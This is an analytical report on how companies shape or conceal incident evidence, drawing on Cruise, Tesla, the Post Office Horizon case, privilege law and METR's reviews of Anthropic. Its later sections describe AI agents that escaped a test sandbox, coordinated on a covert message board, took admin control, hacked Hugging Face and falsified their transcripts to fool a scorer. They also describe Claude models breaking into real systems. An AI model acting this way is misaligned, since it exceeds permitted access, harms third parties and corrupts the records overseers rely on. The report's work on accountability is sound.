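Cruise also met several public bodies on 3 October, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the taxis. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The company's representatives planned to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left it out too.

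The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage from Cruise on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full footage at the first meeting.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings. The poor connection might explain why Cruise and the DMV gave such different accounts, but not why nobody at Cruise told the officials what had happened.

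The report harshly criticized the company's leaders for poor judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it also said that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise had chosen and paid the law firm, so readers had reason to be more cautious about this finding, which limited the company's liability, than about criticisms that went against its interest.

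In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid a conviction if it meets certain conditions. The charge was under section 1519, one of the offences Congress created after the Enron case. The admission goes further on intent than Quinn Emanuel's report did, although Cruise made it to settle a criminal case and it is not the same as a verdict after a trial.

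Cruise paid two other penalties for its incomplete disclosures: $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 in a settlement with California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars. With the criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million. The loss of its permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine senior staff and about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though cost and competition also influenced that decision.

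Cruise had recorded the only complete video, but it could not control the footage or the account of it once several agencies were involved. The DMV discovered the omission because officials talked to each other. An AI developer that has to report an incident to only one office would not face this check unless that office shared the report with others who had dealt with the company.

### The data from a Tesla crash

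In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The driver had been looking for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data from the crash, then deleted its own copy. When Angulo and the Benavides family sued, Tesla said it could not find the data. But police had kept the car's computers, and an expert for the plaintiffs recovered enough from the Autopilot computer to show that the car had sent the package successfully. Tesla then found it on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence, while the company's lawyers said it had handled the request badly but had not meant to conceal anything.

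In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. The jury ruled on the car's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers. It did not decide whether Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, and the size of the award does not prove that it did.

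The plaintiffs were fortunate that the car itself had recorded some of the data and that Tesla did not have the car. A person harmed by an AI agent running in a data centre will usually have no equivalent machine to examine. If the developer says it can't find the transcript, the victim can't tell from their own logs whether the developer ever had one.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Many had done nothing wrong. Faults in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that did not exist.

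English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The subpostmasters could see their own branches' figures but not the records of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Without those records, a defendant who suspected the software had little evidence beyond her own testimony.

In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had known about bugs in Horizon and failed to mention them in evidence for the courts. He thought the Post Office could no longer rely on the engineer as an expert witness. Subpostmasters who had already been convicted did not learn of this advice until their appeals more than seven years later.

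Clarke gave further advice that August, after hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred minutes of a conference call about problems with Horizon. He warned that the Post Office had a duty to record and retain such material. His written advice survived as evidence of the instruction, whether or not staff fully carried it out.

A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters forced the disclosure of more of the records. One of the most important was Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which the Post Office had resisted producing. In it, engineers described faults and how to deal with them. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that Fujitsu could alter the accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office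 settled the case for £57.75 million, much of which went on legal costs.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed in its duties to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and that prosecuting these people had been an affront to justice. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

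The Post Office did not directly control Fujitsu's log, but Fujitsu was hardly neutral, since it had built the system and wanted to keep the contract. Its records did not help the early defendants. They became useful only when the subpostmasters had enough money and numbers to sue, and a court could order that the records be disclosed. An AI developer's cloud provider or contractor may similarly hold an incriminating log for years without giving it to anyone.

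### How the concealment came to light

Evidence outside the custodian's control was decisive at Srebrenica and in the Cruise, Tesla and Post Office cases. At Andersen and KPMG, by contrast, people inside the firms discovered the misconduct and the firms reported it. Both firms depended on regulators that could inspect their work or demand their files, so they had more reason to come forward than a company that nobody inspects.

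Relying on insiders to report wrongdoing is risky even when many of them know about it. One suspicious partner was enough to expose the scheme at KPMG, but at Andersen scores of people helped to destroy documents, and House investigators could not find one who had objected. An AI developer may need fewer people to conceal something, since one engineer can delete thousands of transcripts with a short program.

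These cases can't show how often concealment succeeds, because people discovered all of them. They can't even prove that outside evidence makes discovery more likely. It played the decisive part in four of the six, but two quite different situations could produce that proportion:

| | Concealments with outside evidence | Of these, discovered | Concealments without it | Of these, discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
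| Outside evidence doubles the chance of discovery | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Outside evidence makes no difference | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In both situations, the discovered cases would include 40 with outside evidence and 20 without it. The details of the cases support the first explanation, since it is hard to see how the Tesla plaintiffs could have traced the missing data without the car's computer. But nobody knows how many concealments remain undiscovered. To estimate this, a regulator would have to check the records of randomly chosen companies that nobody suspects, much as the researchers in Gujarat remeasured factories' pollution.

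## Controlling scope, privilege and publication

A company can shape what an inquiry finds without destroying or altering any records. It can choose the period and questions the inquiry covers, have its lawyers run the investigation, lend the investigators its engineers, or edit the report before publication. Most of these practices are legal, and some are sensible.

### Dates, questions and data

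In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online, and they regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought.

Anthropic withdrew much of this account in September. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the target was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the incidents show biased reasoning and recklessness. It also admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

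If the inquiry had covered only how the models got online, it could have ended with the accurate finding that the network was misconfigured. Readers would then have learned nothing about how the models behaved once online.

The choice of data also affected what the investigation found. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that Anthropic had overlooked one set of tests, and they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar severity.

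The smaller search had found three of the four incidents, but an outsider who received only those 141,000 transcripts could have read every one correctly and still missed the January incident.

Limiting the dates of an inquiry can exclude evidence in the same way. An inquiry confined to April through July would have missed the January incident, however good its data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI set the dates for the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack.

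### How lawyers can keep a report secret

In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose was to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts of such a document by showing that she has a substantial need for them and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. The lawyers' opinions have much stronger protection.

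Privilege exists so that clients will tell their lawyers the truth. Aviation's no-blame rule is also meant to encourage candour, but an aviation inquiry normally ends in a public report, while the findings of a privileged inquiry may stay confidential.

The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. A transcript that existed before the company consulted a lawyer does not become privileged when the company sends it to one. An engineer may have to testify about what she saw, though not about what she told the company's lawyers. The company can therefore protect its analysis more easily than its records. After an AI failure, protecting the analysis may be enough to delay a victim, who could need months to work out from millions of pages of transcripts what the developer's staff already know.

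Two rulings on data breaches show when a court will order a company to hand over its analysis of a breach. In 2019 a hacker took the personal data of about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank's outside law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers who sued asked for the report, but Capital One claimed it was protected as work product. Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to produce it in May 2020, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order a month later.

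Anderson asked whether Mandiant would have written substantially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The evidence suggested it would have. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the new agreement through the law firm covered the same services on the same terms. The bank first paid for the work as a business expense rather than a legal one. It later gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

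In 2017, hackers stole the files of Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman seeking asylum in the United States, from his law firm, Clark Hill. Guo sued the firm, which claimed to have run two inquiries, one by its usual security company for ordinary business and another by the consultants Duff & Phelps for its lawyers. Judge James Boasberg found in January 2021 that the record did not support this. Duff & Phelps had written the only real report, which contained pages of advice on improving the firm's security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg also rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege because he concluded that Clark Hill had wanted the consultants' security expertise, not legal advice from its lawyer.

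A company can run two inquiries and keep the one for its lawyers confidential, if the two really are separate. In 2015 a judge in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of one team's work for its lawyers after a breach, because another team had investigated for ordinary business purposes. These are all trial-court decisions, which don't bind other judges. But a company will probably struggle to withhold a report that it would have needed anyway, or that it shared like any other business document.

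This gives companies a reason not to learn from their failures. A report that tells engineers what to repair is more useful for safety but harder to keep secret. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers often told forensic companies not to recommend improvements and restricted which of the client's staff could see the conclusions.

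An AI developer could do the same by having lawyers direct the staff who read and replay its transcripts. Even assessors with deep access might not see the results. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams, but that legally privileged information remains off limits. Readers of an incident report written under those terms should ask how much of the company's own analysis its lawyers controlled.

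A company can still choose to publish a lawyers' report, as Cruise did after its robotaxi crash, but readers can't tell how many less favorable reports other companies have withheld.

### Experts from the company under investigation

Even a strong public investigator may need the company's help. The NTSB has only about 400 employees and can't keep a specialist in every engine and flight computer, so it designates some organisations as parties to an investigation. A party must have had people, products or activities involved in the accident and be able to supply qualified technical staff. In aviation, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and the FAA.

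The parties' experts work in groups under NTSB staff and help establish the facts, for example by examining a failed component. They don't take part in the board's analysis or its decision on the probable cause, though each party can submit its own proposed findings for the public file. The NTSB does not let lawyers or insurers represent a party.

*Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the NTSB requested from the research organisation RAND, criticised this system. RAND concluded that parties might pursue interests other than preventing the next accident, because a crash can expose a manufacturer to enormous claims for damages. It also concluded that the system could be unreliable in complex cases. RAND recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts, such as those in universities and government laboratories, but did not propose abolishing the system.

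There is a good case for keeping the parties. The people who designed a part usually know most about how it can fail, and a manufacturer that helps find a fault can start repairing it before the final report. The parties also watch each other. If the manufacturer blames the pilots, the pilots' union has the motive and the knowledge to object.

An AI inquiry may have only one party with technical knowledge, leaving nobody else well placed to object, but some will have more than one. The same outside partner built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's incidents happened, so it might dispute Anthropic's account of the misconfiguration. The companies whose systems the models entered might dispute both accounts. An investigator could give all of them the same factual evidence and publish their competing explanations.

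The NTSB also has to control what parties disclose during an investigation. On 25 June 2024 Boeing briefed journalists on the Alaska Airlines door-plug accident while the investigation was still open. Two days later the NTSB announced that Boeing had released non-public information and had offered its own analysis of facts that were already public. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person responsible, when the board was looking for the probable cause.

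Boeing, which apologised, remained a party but lost access to the information the investigation produced, and it could not question witnesses at the public hearing in August. The NTSB said it would subpoena any records it still needed from Boeing. It also promised to inform the Justice Department's fraud division, which was dealing with Boeing over an earlier agreement that had let the company avoid prosecution.

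The NTSB could exclude Boeing because it didn't depend on Boeing's goodwill for evidence. An investigator invited by an AI developer would probably lose access to the transcripts if they excluded the developer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published several reports on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They assessed risks and the pace of research rather than investigating an incident, but they show how much the terms of publication can vary even between the same two organisations.

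On 20 October METR published a review of how Anthropic had assessed the risk of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to redact than in a deeper inquiry.

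Jurkovic and colleagues began their review under older terms, but by the time it appeared, Anthropic had announced that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

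METR's most ambitious report, published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives both figures and stresses how uncertain they are.

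Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed much of the evidence for them. "Some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted," METR said, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal, according to a German version of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

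METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis, as thezvi notes, so other experts can't find out why METR's understanding changed or judge whether it should change again.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

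METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If Anthropic had mainly been trying to avoid embarrassment, it would have had good reason to remove those judgements. Still, readers have little evidence to check them against.

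### The agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents

METR also has an agreement with Anthropic that does concern incidents. On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. METR has access to the wider set of transcripts and can speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Anthropic's October terms rule out a veto over findings on incidents, which presumably covers this investigation.

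Eight weeks from 9 September was 4 November. METR published a report the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that it was separate from this investigation. A copy of METR's *Updates* page from 23 November lists no report on the incidents, but this is only weak evidence that none had appeared, because the page also omits METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigation may also have started late or needed an extension.

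### What a redaction summary is worth

METR puts a redaction summary near the top of many of its reports. This is a short statement of what the company was entitled to remove and whether it removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. The table compares three of these summaries.

| METR's report | What Anthropic could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risk | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and no change to the conclusions |
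| November report on acceleration | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence |
| November companion review | Redact non-public information | The text describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |

These statements are better than silent editing. Someone who compares the October and November reports can see that the second requires more trust from the reader, even though METR had far better access for it. A summary can also cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

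Readers who learn only that important evidence is missing can't judge how strong it was or how else someone might interpret it. METR acknowledged in November that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It added a table of the main evidence showing what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing but still can't assess it.

The summary also depends on what the assessor considers important. Suppose a report on an escaped agent concludes that a faulty network caused the escape, and the company redacts when a manager first saw an alert. The assessor could truthfully state that no redaction affected her conclusions about the network. But the company would have removed the most useful line in the report for a victim who wanted to know whether it could have stopped the attack sooner.

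A redaction summary also does not cover evidence that the assessor never saw. If the company withholds a dataset from her, her report will contain nothing from it to redact. The assessor may also leave out a passage because she expects the company to object, and the summary will not record that omission. A summary is therefore much more informative alongside a list of what the assessor requested but did not receive.

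When a company can veto publication, readers can't tell whether it has blocked any reviews unless they know how many it commissioned. Suppose it commissions ten and blocks two. The public sees the other eight, each with a truthful statement that the company did not veto it. If the company had blocked none, all ten would carry the same statement. Assessors should therefore announce each engagement when it begins.

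### The next invitation

The company can also influence a report by deciding which evaluators to work with again. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions. CNA reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, and that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after seeing its current review.

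A trial period is reasonable when a company is about to trust outsiders with confidential information. But it gives SecureBio a reason to write a review that Anthropic likes, even if nobody at either organisation intends this. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by setting the conditions for promotion in advance and basing them on security and competence.

METR's history suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer and still keep working with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR far deeper access that summer. However, METR is unusually well known and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it can risk annoying a developer more easily than a small new evaluator can.

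### When redaction is justified

Companies have good reasons to redact passwords, unrepaired weaknesses and personal data, and investigators can usually explain a failure without publishing any of these.

Outside assessors can be targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Its precautions against leaks include a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Even with such precautions, each additional person who holds confidential information adds some risk of a leak.

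Trade secrets are harder to judge because the facts that make a model valuable may also make it dangerous. The companies have discussed having their staff observe embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both measures could protect secrets, but an engineer may be less frank when a colleague is listening, and evaluators who see only one company can't easily tell which of its practices are unusual.

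McCandlish's argument about the roadmap is worth taking seriously, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could plausibly make other developers faster. But it also implies that the more powerful the methods an assessor finds, the stronger the company's reason to hide them, so the public may see the least evidence for the most alarming findings.

One remedy would be for a second expert, chosen by someone other than the company, to read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and compare it with the published one. The expert would then state publicly whether the redactions were justified and whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, the company gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR (2025). This is only a partial precedent, because METR was checking a report that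 Anthropic had written, while the November report would need someone to check METR's own work.

A second reader adds only one more opinion, and the company might object to every candidate who knows enough to be useful. A court or regulator could settle such objections if it had the power.

Freedom-of-information law offers another model. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), American courts have been able to make an agency list each document it withholds and justify withholding it, and a judge can read disputed documents in private. An AI company could likewise be required to give a reason for each redaction, so that it couldn't cite security for a passage that was merely embarrassing.

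Comments on drafts need similar treatment, since a company may use them to persuade an investigator to soften a finding, even if nothing is redacted. Under Annex 13, countries that took part in an aviation inquiry normally have 60 days to comment on the draft report. If the investigating country doesn't accept a comment, the country that made it can have it attached to the final report. An investigator of AI failures could publish the company's comments in the same way, with any secrets removed.

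Each redaction could also expire after 12 months unless the company justifies it again. A password is harmless once someone has changed it, and a method that gives a company an advantage now may be common knowledge a year later. Personal data would need longer protection, but much of the evidence about why a system failed would eventually become public.

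## The outside investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face attack

Wijk and colleagues worked under most of these controls when they examined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could cut the text. The team published enough about its terms, evidence and doubts for readers to judge how much difference the controls made.

### From a missing file to an attack

The agents' unauthorised cooperation began two months before the attack. On 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, creating a message board that OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.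 An internal team noticed the board and the internet access at about that time.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weakness the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know how significant the message board was.

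OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, and by the evening of 8 July some of them had set up a new board on the replacement server. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had exposed online. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They took control of 41 of the worker programs that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

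At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents caused the 12 July stoppage, but they don't know what. OpenAI could presumably find out from its own logs.

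### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own infrastructure, which agents were attacking by then. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already cancelled two while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI discovered that it was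 responsible. Neither company could easily have connected the two incidents from its own records.

In its first response, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July and preserved the files on the outside service before removing them. It also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew they had compromised. Its account of that response does not mention copying the machines first. OpenAI had good reason to hurry, because the agents had reached the system that managed much of its research computing. But reinstalling the machines may have destroyed the only record of some of what the agents did there.

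OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. In an update to the same page on 29 July, it announced the outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research and said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of what its models had done. CrowdStrike had been at work for longer and in a different role. OpenAI's technical report describes it as an expert retained to assist the company's lawyers, so its analysis may be privileged. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face also said it had used outside forensic specialists.

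### The terms of reference

OpenAI and the three researchers reached their agreement on 29 July. It allowed them to ask:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

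OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The impossible tasks partly explain the attack, but the question also draws attention to a test that outside researchers had designed.

The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, planned remedies and own investigation, as well as the extent of the security breach and any unrelated victims.

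OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the package server that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates are sensible if the subject is only the attack on Hugging Face. But on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator control. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board and adopted one of the first group's practices, but they did not pursue this because it happened after 13 July.

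In practice, the investigators could study an even shorter period, because almost all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators saw only one earlier transcript, from the agent that OpenAI believed had first gained administrator control. It showed the agent finding a message board that was already in use.

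The messages on that earlier board may still exist. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the switch to a new server on 6 July erased them. OpenAI also says that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. Both statements could be true if the agents lost access to the messages but OpenAI kept a copy. In that case, an investigator could still read what the agents told each other in June, although someone who read only the outside report would probably assume that the messages were gone.

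### What each visit changed

The researchers' understanding of the attack changed with each of their three visits to OpenAI.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A first draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Approximate times for actions, and evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
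| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI selected the first 80 transcripts. When the researchers asked for more, it added about 200 and a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the final day. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share.

On 3 August the researchers asked for a much wider set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble all the data. At that point the public report was going to be based on about 285 transcripts.

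During the second visit, the researchers learned that OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three, and a more careful search by OpenAI found six. Fifteen messages is a small sample, but OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It invited the researchers back to see a fuller set.

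For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts by the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location and the prefix agents put on their messages. An outsider can understand this rule and see what it might miss, whereas the earlier method depended on someone at OpenAI knowing in advance what an intrusion would look like.

The researchers used the fuller set to correct some basic errors. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that directed hundreds of others. They also ran a new search for tampering and found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended on 6 August, its report would probably have overstated the reliability of the transcripts.

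### How complete the final record was

To measure completeness, the researchers drew another 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Their appendix gives this tally:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
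| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found a script that probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These figures add up to 101. The text of the report gives 93 messages with a known action and six more with a known agent, which leaves one of the 100 untraced. The table may count one message twice, since a footnote describes a message that fits two rows. A background script sent it hours after the agent's transcript ended. The error hardly affects the result, but a second team with the same data could settle this kind of error in minutes.

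Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. If 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages came from those agents, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 94.6 percent to almost 100 percent, so their figure is a good estimate but not a guaranteed minimum. They estimate that the transcripts record less of the activity, a bit over 90 percent, because many have gaps or stop early.

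Some of the gaps come from resets. When an agent's container crashed and restarted, the agent returned to an earlier state and its transcript lost the most recent part. Both messages in the table's reset row came from one agent, whose chain of thought mentions messages under its name that it did not remember sending. The researchers first calculated from the timing of the resets that they had lost 7.5 percent of the agents' activity. They thought this was too high and settled on 3 to 4 percent. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

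The test also can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the main board, because it starts from messages there. The first 285 transcripts partly make up for this, because OpenAI chose them for signs of intrusion whether or not the agent had used the board. Agents also communicated in other places, including an outside file service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages on the package server. The researchers found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

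Agents could also have deleted or edited messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator control of the system that ran it. The researchers found that agents had tried to do this earlier, but found no successful attempts. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in a way that matters, but they had no transcripts from the later period to confirm this.

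The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the correct time, such as in a website's reply. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate, and its worst estimate was about nine hours off. The order of events over a day is probably right, but a claim that one agent made a discovery minutes before another is less reliable.

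### False entries in the transcripts

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. These entries show a command or a result that does not match what happened on the agent's computer. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one agent that the researchers knew had falsified entries.

The agents had worked out how to produce the data that would count as proof of success, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Agents spent days trying to deceive this imagined scorer, and in doing so damaged the record that human investigators would need.

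The damage appears to have been small. Every falsified entry the researchers found was an obvious test of the technique, and they saw no sign that an agent had used it on a large scale to hide something important. The 7 percent figure is a share of transcripts, and the share of entries that were false must be far lower. The agents also showed little sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought. An agent that falsified a result often wrote openly about doing so, and others discussed the technique on the board, so investigators had two other records to compare with the false one.

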